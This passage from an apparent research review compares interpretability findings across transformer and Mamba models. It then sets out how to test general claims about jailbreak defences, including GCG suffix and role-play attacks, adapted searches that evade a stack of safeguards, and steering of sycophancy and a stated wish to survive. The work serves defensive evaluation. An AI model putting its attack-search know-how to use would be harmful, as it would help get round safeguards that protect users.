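| Timing in training | The part appears after a similar amount of training | The heads develop along similar trajectories |
| Position | The part has the same layer or relative depth | The heads tend to have similar relative depths |
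| Relation to other parts | The part works with similar partners | Each works with a previous-token head |
| Place in weight space | The part's weights lie in a similar region | Trott gives none |

Trott treats shared function as the minimum and the other kinds as further evidence. The shared relation adds little evidence here, because an induction circuit includes a previous-token head by definition.

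He also explains why induction heads are likely to recur in other models. Copying from an earlier repetition directly helps a model predict the next token, which is its training objective. Many concepts that interest safety researchers, such as deception, are much less directly linked to that objective, so the recurrence of induction heads is only weak evidence that mechanisms for those concepts recur too.

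### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and examined them at 16 points in training. The test sentences came from ten English stories. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the average previous-token attention is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

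where A_h(i, i−1) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. Suppose a sentence has the four tokens "The dog ran home", and the shares are 0.9 from "dog" to "The", 0.6 from "ran" to "dog" and 0.3 from "home" to "ran". The score is then 1.8/3, or 0.6. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score 0.36 on this sentence but only 0.14 on one with 20 tokens, so a given score is more meaningful for a long sentence.

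At each checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head in the model. In all four model sizes, this maximum began to rise around step 1,000, or after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all the models.

This is good evidence of a shared onset, but the timing is not very precise because the nearest earlier checkpoint is at step 512. All the Pythia models also process about 2 million tokens per step, so the experiment can't show whether the onset depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens.

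Position varied more than timing. In the 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Positions agreed poorly between model sizes, although scores tended to peak in the middle layers and fall in later ones. When Trott divided previous-token attention by tokens' attention to themselves, the timing results stayed essentially the same, but the positional results did not.

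Larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper slope and a higher peak. If the logarithm in the regression is base 10, as it is elsewhere in the paper, the fitted peak is about 0.10 higher at 410M parameters than at 14M. Part of this difference may come from taking the maximum score across heads, since larger models have more heads and the maximum tends to rise with the number of scores.

Trott deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple type of head and closely related models. All 36 models belong to one suite, trained on one dataset, and the largest is very small by current standards. He also measured where heads attend but did not remove any heads to see what they contribute. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a single head often has several roles and that attention patterns can be misleading. Two heads with the same score could therefore copy different information from the previous token,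 and later layers could use that information differently.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extends the timing result to a less mechanical task, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. Candidate heads for this task emerged along similar trajectories in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, though both models belong to the same suite.

### Matching every head between training runs

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs without first choosing a function to look for. They trained GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers from scratch, in 26 configurations. Most configurations had 50 training runs with different seeds, and the largest, with 124 million parameters, had five. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other runs, then averaged these similarities.

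In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in layer 5. Other configurations also had their least stable heads near the middle, and the drop in similarity was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though for some middle-layer heads it was in a neighbouring layer. This fits the shift between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M.

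The dip may exaggerate how much the middle layers differ between runs. Heads in early and late layers resemble others in their own layer, so each has many chances of a close match in another run. Middle-layer heads are more distinct, and a head with an unusual pattern matches closely only if the other run has a head with a similar pattern.

The similarity scores also depend on prompt length and the optimiser. They fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Switching from Adam to AdamW, which limits the growth of the weights, made heads in the deeper models more similar while hardly changing prediction quality. Two teams could use the same architecture and data, get equally good models and still disagree about whether a head recurs because both trained with Adam instead of AdamW.

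### Models without attention heads

Mamba, the recurrent design that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is a state-space model. In place of attention heads and MLPs, each layer has many channels that each keep a small state s, a fixed-size summary of the text so far. For one channel, with input x_t and output y_t at token t,

$$s_t = \bar{A}_t \odot s_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D x_t$$

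where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Ā_t determines how much of the old state survives, B̄_t how the new input enters it, and C_t what the layer reads from it. All three depend on the current input, so Mamba can keep some information and discard the rest. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token's values with those of the three tokens before it. Information can therefore move between tokens through either the convolution or the state.

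RWKV, the other recurrent design, uses a simplified form of attention. Both designs keep the residual stream, so methods that only read or change that stream need little adaptation. Barez and colleagues report that attempts to transfer methods have had varying success. The primary studies show that a method can run on a new model even when the conclusion it supported in the old model does not hold in the new one.

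### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods that use the residual stream. For steering, they added the difference between the mean activations for answers that show a behaviour and for answers that don't. They tested this on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a stated wish to survive.

Steering worked unchanged on the recurrent models, and its effect was greatest in the middle layers, as in transformers. At the best layer, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. Steering had a weaker but more consistent effect on RWKV than on Llama 2, although these two models were not trained on matched data.

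The researchers had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer, but the results don't support this. Changing the state directly also steered the models, but combining it with ordinary steering added only a little to the effect.

The tuned lens decodes a layer's activations into a next-token prediction, as the logit lens does, but first applies a small correction trained for that layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, its predictions were better than the logit lens's and improved steadily with depth.

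In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly return the token the model has just read. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and decode predictions, unlike the other models they tested. A researcher who took the lens output at these layers for the model's first guess at the next token would be wrong.

For the third method, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes found the true answers to hard questions with Bob. Across six probing methods, the average AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and from 0.66 to 0.75 for BTLM. The paper's summary gives 0.52 for one BTLM probe, but that probe's results on the separate tasks average about 0.7, so the 0.52 is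 probably an error.

The main conclusion therefore carried over, along with some of its limits. Most probes were close to chance on modular addition and squaring in both models.

### Tracing and editing facts

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer. They first asked which activations matter when a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", the answer is "basketball". They ran the prompt again with Pelé as the subject, restored one activation from the original run and measured how much of the original answer's probability returned:

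$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.8 originally, 0.1 with Pelé and 0.45 after the restoration, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.35/0.7, or 0.5.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested Mamba on 400 facts. Restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in early to middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers, the same pattern researchers had found in GPT models. In transformers, the MLPs specialise in the earlier of these two positions. Sen Sharma and colleagues found no part of Mamba that had a strong effect at the early position but not at the late one.

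They then tried ROME, which inserts a new fact by making a small, structured change to one weight matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it for a matrix in the transformer's MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, so they applied ROME to three other matrices in each layer and scored the edits on 2,000 facts. To score well, an edit had to take effect, survive rewording and leave similar facts unchanged. Edits to each of the three matrices scored well over a range of early to middle layers.

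Editing works in Mamba, but this does not show where Mamba stores facts, because edits to three different matrices can succeed. Earlier work on transformers also found that the best places to edit are not always those that tracing identifies.

### Circuits for names and repeated text

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, applied circuit analysis to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. They used a three-name version of the task Elimadi used on GPT-2. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, the model should name Lucas.

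Researchers replaced a model's activations with those from prompts in which the names had been changed, and looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to pass task information between tokens. Layer 39 was in every set. Its convolution moves information about each name one position forward, and by changing the layer's internal representations, they could make the model output a different name. Two automatic tools for finding circuits also produced sparse graphs.

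The interpretability tools carried over to Mamba, but the known GPT-2 circuit did not. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) recounts that this circuit includes "name-mover" heads, which promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one. Mamba has no heads to compare with these. The tasks also differ slightly, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found prompts with two names too simple to be informative.

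Research on induction suggests a reason for the previously unexplained shift of names one position forward in Mamba. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) found induction circuits in Mamba with a structure like those in transformers, except that Mamba writes information about a token into its state one position later. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) traces Mamba's induction on a synthetic recall task to the convolution rather than the state-space step.

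*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a minimal circuit that fits both results. At "Potter", the convolution joins "Harry" and "Potter" into a pair, which the layer stores in its state. When "Harry" appears again, the layer uses it to retrieve "Potter". The pair isn't complete until the second token arrives, which would explain the delay. In this circuit, the convolution does the job of the previous-token head.

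By Trott's criteria, induction has the same function in the two architectures and its steps are related in a similar way, but different parts carry out those steps. The parts can also change within Mamba, which learned induction more like that of attention on a related retrieval task when researchers removed its short convolutions.

Induction may also behave differently in Mamba than in transformers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that induction needs longer contexts in Mamba. This finding relies on the similarity between states at matching positions, which is weaker evidence of cause than removing a component would provide.

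### Whether larger models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that models represent information in increasingly similar ways as they grow and train on more data. Trott suggests that larger, better models might then develop more similar mechanisms too. If so, carefully studying one large model would help us understand others.

Some evidence suggests that findings carry over between models. The training curves of previous-token attention agreed more closely between two larger Pythia models of different sizes than between two smaller ones. Wang and colleagues used SAEs to compare two architectures, transformers and Mamba, and found that most features were similar.

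The Pythia trend is not very strong evidence. Curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly whatever produces them, and the average correlation between models of different sizes was already 0.95. Trott also calculated the ratio of each size's distance from the other sizes to the variation among its own seeds. This ratio fell from 11.4 at 14M to 2.4 at 160M, as expected under convergence, but rose to 4.0 at 410M. Bali and colleagues found that adding layers made the middle attention heads less alike between runs, although their largest model had only 124 million parameters.

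Even if representations converge across models, the mechanisms that produce them may differ. For example, a transformer and a Mamba model can both represent the previous token at each position, but the transformer does this with an attention head and Mamba does it with a convolution. A probe could find this information in both models, and a similarity measure might score the two representations as nearly the same.

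The same gap may exist between two training runs of a single architecture. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the attention heads that write to it, which could explain how models with different heads produce similar outputs. The size of the difference in stability is uncertain because they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of attention patterns, and equal scores on the two measures don't represent the same degree of similarity.

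Researchers also have not settled how similar the representations of different architectures are. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a fixed-size state changes the concepts a model learns.

If different models converge on similar representations, that would help a developer who monitors the residual stream with probes more than one who wants to disable a mechanism by removing the part responsible.

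## What a test must show to support a general claim

A testable claim specifies the models, layers, SAE settings, attack families, attacker's budget and outcome it covers. No experiment can settle whether "SAEs are fragile" or "this defence is robust", because neither claim is specific enough to determine what would count against it. The table restates two earlier results as testable claims.

| | "SAEs are fragile" | "An inserted SAE stops jailbreaks" |
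|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma2-9B | Six open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters |
| Layer | 30 of 42 | One layer in each model |
| SAE | One public SAE with about 131,000 latents | One public SAE for each model |
| Attack family | Optimised one-token edits | GCG suffixes made for the defended model |
| Attacker's budget | At most 2,000 candidate tokens per position, full access to weights | One suffix search per request, full access to weights |
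| Outcome | Share of the top latents that stay on the list | Share of 218 harmful requests that succeed |
| Result | 20 to 30 percent | Median of 20 percent, down from 53 |

The restated claims also make it easier to see what was not tested. For example, both results use only one SAE per model, so we don't know whether they would hold for an SAE trained with a different seed.

### Naming the quantity

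The outcome needs the most care in claims about mechanisms. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should specify their estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if they could compute it exactly. They say researchers should also name the interventions the claim covers and the equivalence class, meaning the set of explanations the evidence cannot tell apart.

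Refusal is the main example. A probe that predicts refusals shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer's activations. If adding a vector makes the model refuse, the researcher can claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the vector is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new jailbreaks.

More data of the same kind does not always rule out competing explanations. If the honest answers in a dataset are also the formal ones, the labels "honesty" and "formality" fit a latent that fires on them equally well, however many such answers the researcher collects. To tell the two labels apart, the researcher would need examples of formal lies and casual truths.

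Joshi and colleagues also had a language model compare the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take 53.5 percent of the 185 claims as stronger causal claims than the methods support. Typically, researchers replace some activations, see the behaviour change and say they have found "the circuit". The figure falls to 47.0 percent if phrases that may be conventional are excluded, and it was 41.9 percent when the same language model repeated the task with a fixed prompt. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The coding also ignored hedges, treating "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

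A claim can also be too detailed to carry over. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to vary the seed, model size and implementation, then state the explanation at a level of detail that holds across those changes. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. For example, the claim that a head in the middle layers copies names might hold for several models, even if "head 5 in layer 7 copies names" describes only one.

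### Assumptions behind an extrapolation

Developers usually want to know about a model that nobody has tested. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, set out what has to be true before a result from other models applies to it. They write about changes to a training recipe, which covers every controllable choice behind a model, but their definitions also fit a defence. If y is an outcome such as the attack success rate (ASR), a is a change such as inserting an SAE, and ψ is the recipe, the effect of the change is

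$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

where y(∅) is the outcome without the change. A result from a tested model ψ′ applies to a target model ψ only if τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). A researcher who averages over many models has to assume instead that the average effect equals the effect in the target. This holds if the effect is the same in every model and may fail if it is not.

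The six models with inserted SAEs illustrate each situation. Against suffixes made for the defended model, the SAE lowered the ASR by 29 to 39 percentage points, so the average of 35 describes all six fairly well. On plain harmful requests, the average reduction was 15 points, but individual models ranged from a fall of nearly 33 points to a rise of 7. A developer who relied on the average would expect the SAE to help Llama 3.1 8B, but it made that model comply more often. Testing more models would make the average more precise but not more accurate for Llama. König and colleagues describe this as a basic tension in studies that pool model families.

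Whether a result carries over to another model is a question of external validity. A result can also be too noisy, which threatens statistical validity, or have a different cause from the one claimed, which threatens internal validity. If newer public models resist an attack better than older ones, for example, the reason could be their architecture, their data or anything else that changed in the meantime. Construct validity concerns whether the experiment measures what it is meant to measure. A check for refusal phrases lacks construct validity if the question is whether replies are harmful.

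Researchers often use small models to predict how large ones will behave. König and colleagues cite a group that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But several studies found that such predictions hold only while the mix of training data stays the same, and another found that conclusions about which data to use can reverse when other training settings change. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot learn anything about it from smaller models. Showing that results from small models extend to large ones therefore requires at least a few tests at the larger scale.

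### Disclosing assumptions and re-running research

Extrapolations are easier to judge when authors state the assumptions behind them. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a separate paper with the same short title, proposes a disclosure rule for interpretability papers. Authors would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would number the assumptions and give the evidence for each, along with a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. For example, a paper claiming that one latent controls a behaviour might list the assumption that the SAE recovers the model's own features, and test it by retraining the SAE with another seed.

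Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five relied instead on a validation metric, such as how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces, and three more partly did. A good score on such a metric doesn't show that the explanation is right. In one of the ten papers, researchers patched the direction they thought was responsible and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change by patching a perpendicular direction.

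A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated section and counted 19 to 26 papers that substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on the coding rule. However, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. Their failure to find one therefore adds almost nothing to the first audit, in which a coder searched the main texts of ten papers and found none. The two coders also agreed poorly on disclosure, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is.

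They acknowledge that authors might fill such a section with stock phrases, and want reviewers to look for real tests. But even when a paper lists its assumptions well, someone else still has to test them.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system that automates some of that testing. It re-runs the code of an interpretability project, then tests whether the findings hold on a new model and new data, and whether the method works on a similar task. The system was applied to 30 projects, 20 by AI research agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human reviewers on more than 80 percent of the checks, caught 67 of the 87 problems the reviewers had found, and reported 51 more. Versions that could not run the code agreed with the reviewers only about 45 percent of the time.

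The test of generality used by Bai and colleagues is easy to pass. The agent needs only one successful example on a new model, and it may try up to three models or datasets. If a finding held in only 30 percent of models and the agent picked three at random, it would find at least one success 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and required all three to pass, which would lower the figure to 28 percent if the runs were independent. But they probably aren't independent, because the same agent is likely to choose similar models each time.

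Some of the agent's checks were also shallow, confirming only that early layers had a similar function in the new model, which the human experts considered insufficient. Each project had a single human reviewer, who was also an author of the paper. A pass therefore shows that a finding holds beyond its original setting, but not how widely.

### Choosing layers and matching autoencoders

To support a broader claim, researchers have to decide what they will compare before they see any results. Otherwise they may test many layers and report only the best one. Suppose a defence lets through 5 percent of attacks at each of seven layers, and a team tries 50 prompts per layer. The chance that no attack succeeds at a given layer is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent. If the layers' results are independent, the chance of seeing no successful attacks in at least one of the seven is about 43 percent. A team that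 needs to search for the best layer can use one set of prompts to choose it and another to measure its performance.

Layer numbers are also a poor basis for comparing models. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is usually better. Layer 30 is 71 percent of the way through Gemma2-9B but 94 percent of the way through Llama3-8B. When Li and colleagues appended one optimised token, the overlap with the original concepts at layer 30 was 14.5 percent on Gemma and 6.8 percent on Llama, which makes Llama look twice as fragile. At layer 40 of Gemma, which is at 95 percent depth, the overlap was 6.3 percent, close to Llama's 6.8 percent at layer 30.

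Matching layers by relative depth does not remove every difference between models. The overlap was 10.9 percent at 63 percent of Llama's depth, lower than the 17.0 and 14.5 percent at 48 and 71 percent of Gemma's. Trott also found that the positions of previous-token heads agreed poorly between model sizes. Testing several depths, such as 25, 50 and 75 percent, is safer than relying on one supposedly equivalent pair of layers.

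Because each layer and model needs its own SAE, researchers also have to match the SAEs. Ideally, the SAEs would have the same number of active latents (L0) and explain the same share of the variance, but often only one of these can be matched. Researchers can compare the SAEs once at equal L0 and once at equal explained variance, and trust only the conclusions that hold in both comparisons. The greater stability of ReLU latents on GPT-2 is one such conclusion. Training each SAE with at least two seeds helps show whether a difference between settings is larger than the difference between runs.

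### Held-out families and adapted attacks

A held-out family test measures how well a defence works against a kind of attack that was not used to develop it. The researchers first group the attacks into families by how they change the input, and record the grouping. They leave out one family and use only the others to train the defence and make every other choice, including the layer, the latents and the detection threshold. Then they test the defence on the family they left out, and repeat the procedure for each of the other families.

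With five families, this gives five scores, and the lowest is a better guide than the average to how badly the defence might do on a sixth family. If a poor score leads the team to change the defence, the team has used that family in development and needs a new one for the next test.

It is easy to overlook whether an attack was used in tuning. SAEgis, for example, was tested on an attack that had also helped determine its choice of layers. Very similar attacks, such as the two newer ones in that study, belong in the same family.

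Leaving families out simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. To simulate one who does, researchers have to run a new search against every configuration they compare.

To make such searches fair, Alotaibi and Ahmed started each one from prompts that already worked on the undefended model, as a real attacker could. They also kept blocked prompts as material for later ones, because discarding them could stall the search and make a strict filter look stronger than it is. Finally, they ran each search three times with different seeds. Even without a defence, the requests that succeeded in one run only moderately matched those in another (a correlation of 0.62), so a single run per configuration can make a defence look better by luck.

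Testing the parts of a system separately does not replace attacking the whole. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the performance of a stack of safeguards from results for each safeguard, then attacked the complete stack. Wherever the data allowed a meaningful comparison, more attacks succeeded than predicted. The stack also wrongly refused 83 percent of the harmless test prompts, not the predicted 60 percent.

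### How many prompts and how many models

Suppose researchers test n randomly chosen items and none fails. If a share p of all such items would fail, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

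| Items tested without a failure | Upper bound on the share that would fail (%) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3 |
| 13 | 20.6 |
| 29 | 9.8 |
| 59 | 5.0 |
| 218 | 1.4 |

No successes in 218 prompts would mean that at most about 1.4 percent of similar prompts succeed on that model, but it would not limit the share of models that are vulnerable. For a claim about models, each model counts as one item, and it fails if its ASR exceeds a limit that the researchers set in advance. If none of six models fails, as many as 39 percent of similar models still could. Getting that bound below 10 percent takes 29 models with no failures, because the number of models must exceed ln 0.05 / ln 0.9, or 28.4.

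Testing six models on 218 prompts each gives 1,308 results, but these are not 1,308 independent pieces of evidence, because all the prompts for one model pass through the same weights. Let k be the number of models, m the number of prompts per model, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts on the same model. For estimating an average over models, the results are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

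independent ones. With six models, 218 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 58. With 10,000 prompts per model it is still just under 60, because the value can never exceed k/ρ. Beyond a certain point, only more models help.

When researchers attack the same request several times, the attempts are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the interval too narrow. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended Vicuna model 300 times, three times for each of 100 requests, and report an attack success rate of 74 percent with an interval of 69 to 79 percent. That is about as wide as the interval would be if all 300 attempts were independent. With a correlation of 0.62 between attempts on the same request, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 134 independent ones, and an interval meant to cover other harmful requests would run from about 67 to 81 percent. In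 their statistical model, the choice of request accounted for 69 percent of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded.

All these bounds assume random sampling, but researchers test the models they can download, and models from one developer often share data and training methods. Studies found a direction that strongly affects refusal in all 19 chat models they tested. If these models were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of chat models without such a direction would be 15 percent. But the 19 come from four developers, and counting each developer only once raises the bound to 53 percent.

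Random sampling would be the wrong way to test a defence against attacks, even if it were possible, because it estimates the share of attacks that work, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose one suffix in 10,000 gets past a defence. A tester who tries 3,000 random suffixes has a 74 percent chance of finding none, and would then correctly conclude that at most about 0.1 percent of suffixes work. An attacker who follows gradients, or revises the text after each reply, might still find a working suffix in a few dozen tries. Researchers can sample ordinary requests, but they have to search for attacks and report the strongest they find.

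### Averages and interactions

A simple model of the results helps to show what an average can hide. Let y be the ASR for model m, layer ℓ and attack a:

$$y_{m\ell a} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_\ell + \gamma_a + (\beta\gamma)_{\ell a} + e_{m\ell a}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and α, β and γ are the amounts by which each model, layer and attack raises or lowers it. The term (βγ) is an interaction, the extra effect of combining a given layer with a given attack. The last term, e, contains noise and any other interactions. Without interactions, the layer that is better on average would be better against every attack.

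Suppose a team inserts an SAE at an early or a late layer of one model and gets these success rates:

| SAE at | Suffix attack (%) | Role-play attack (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Late layer | 30 | 30 | 30 |

On average, the early layer is better by 5 points. If there were no interaction between layer and attack, it would be better by 5 points against each attack. Suffixes would succeed 15 percent of the time against the early layer and 20 percent against the late one, and role-play would succeed 35 and 40 percent of the time. The interaction shifts each of these rates by 10 points, so the actual rates for the early layer are 5 percent for suffixes and 45 percent for role-play, while the late layer's rate is 30 percent for both. The early layer is therefore 25 points better against suffixes but 15 points worse against role-play. An attacker who always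 uses the stronger attack succeeds 45 percent of the time against the early layer and 30 percent against the late one, so the late layer is better against this attacker even though the early layer is better on average.

If the attacker can try both attacks on every request, researchers also need to report which requests each attack succeeded on, as they do when measuring accuracy under a union of attacks.

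The block rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured on Vicuna show a real interaction. Their safeguards include the middle-layer probe and a filter that blocks text that a language model assigns a low probability.

| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked (%) | Fixed suffix blocked (%) | Adapted fluent prompts blocked (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Middle-layer probe | 89 | 22 | 0 | 37 |

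The filter catches every gibberish suffix and nothing else, the probe catches mainly plain requests, and neither stops the adapted prompts. Judged only by their averages, the two safeguards would look about equally mediocre. The probe's results also depend on the model. On Llama 2, it blocks far more of the suffix and adapted prompts, while the filter's rates are the same.

Researchers need to run each combination of layer, model and attack more than once to distinguish an interaction between these factors from noise. They also need to publish the result for every combination, along with the average and the worst case.

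The worst case needs a second measurement because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. If the true ASR is 10 percent in all of 20 combinations and the team tests 50 prompts in each, the highest observed ASR will typically be about 18 percent. Retesting the worst combination with new prompts and seeds corrects for this. If the claim is that a weakness is widespread, the team should instead check the combination where the attack succeeded least often.

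### Smaller designs and formal guarantees

Testing a complete grid takes a lot of compute. Six models, three layers, three SAE widths with two seeds each and four attack families make 432 combinations. At 200 prompts each, that is 86,400 searches. If each search took the one to three minutes that GCG needed on small models, the total would be 1,440 to 4,320 GPU-hours, without repeats.

Smaller designs can support narrower claims:

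| Design | Combinations | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One successful attack | 1 | The weakness exists in this setting |
| One model, layer and attack, with five SAE seeds | 5 | The result does not depend on a single SAE training run |
| A baseline plus one change at a time | 14 | The effect survives each of these changes on its own |
| Every layer, SAE and attack in one model | 72 | This combination is the worst of those tested in this model |
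| One fixed setting in 29 models, with no failures | 29 | Fewer than 10 percent of similar models fail in this setting |

Changing one factor at a time is popular because it covers every factor with few tests, but it can't detect interactions. In the two-layer example, a team might start with the early layer and the suffix attack, where the rate is 5 percent. Moving the SAE to the later layer adds 25 points and switching to role-play adds 40, so the team would expect 70 percent from both changes together, but the actual rate is 30 percent.

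Another way to save compute is to screen all combinations with a fast attack and run the slow one only where the fast one did best. This works well for finding weaknesses but can't rule them out, because the slow attack may succeed where the fast one fails.

Formal guarantees help most with generalizing across attacks, since they can cover every attack in a defined set, including those nobody has thought of. Sometimes checking every case is enough. At a thousand tests per second, a system could try all 3.75 million one-token replacements in a 15-token prompt in about an hour. If none succeeds, no attacker limited to replacing one token in that prompt can succeed against that model.

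For a linear probe, a short calculation can replace a search for attacks. A change δ to the activations moves the probe's score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, where w is the probe's weight vector. If w has length 2 and a prompt scores 3 above the threshold, no change shorter than 1.5 can flip the result. But developers usually don't know how far a reworded prompt can move the activations, so the bound does not yet guarantee that rewording can't flip the result.

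In interpretability, proofs can reduce the number of models that researchers need to test. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE variant trained on pairs of texts that differ in several concepts. Training provably recovers these concepts, apart from their order and scale, if they vary in ways that meet stated conditions. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the SAE cannot separate them. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size, so researchers can check the data instead of repeating the experiment on larger models. They still need interventions to find out whether a model uses the recovered concepts.

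Guarantees carry over most widely when they come from rules outside the model, such as the fixed plans in CaMeL. They hold whichever model the agent uses and however the attacker words the text, but a web page can still supply false information for steps already in the plan.
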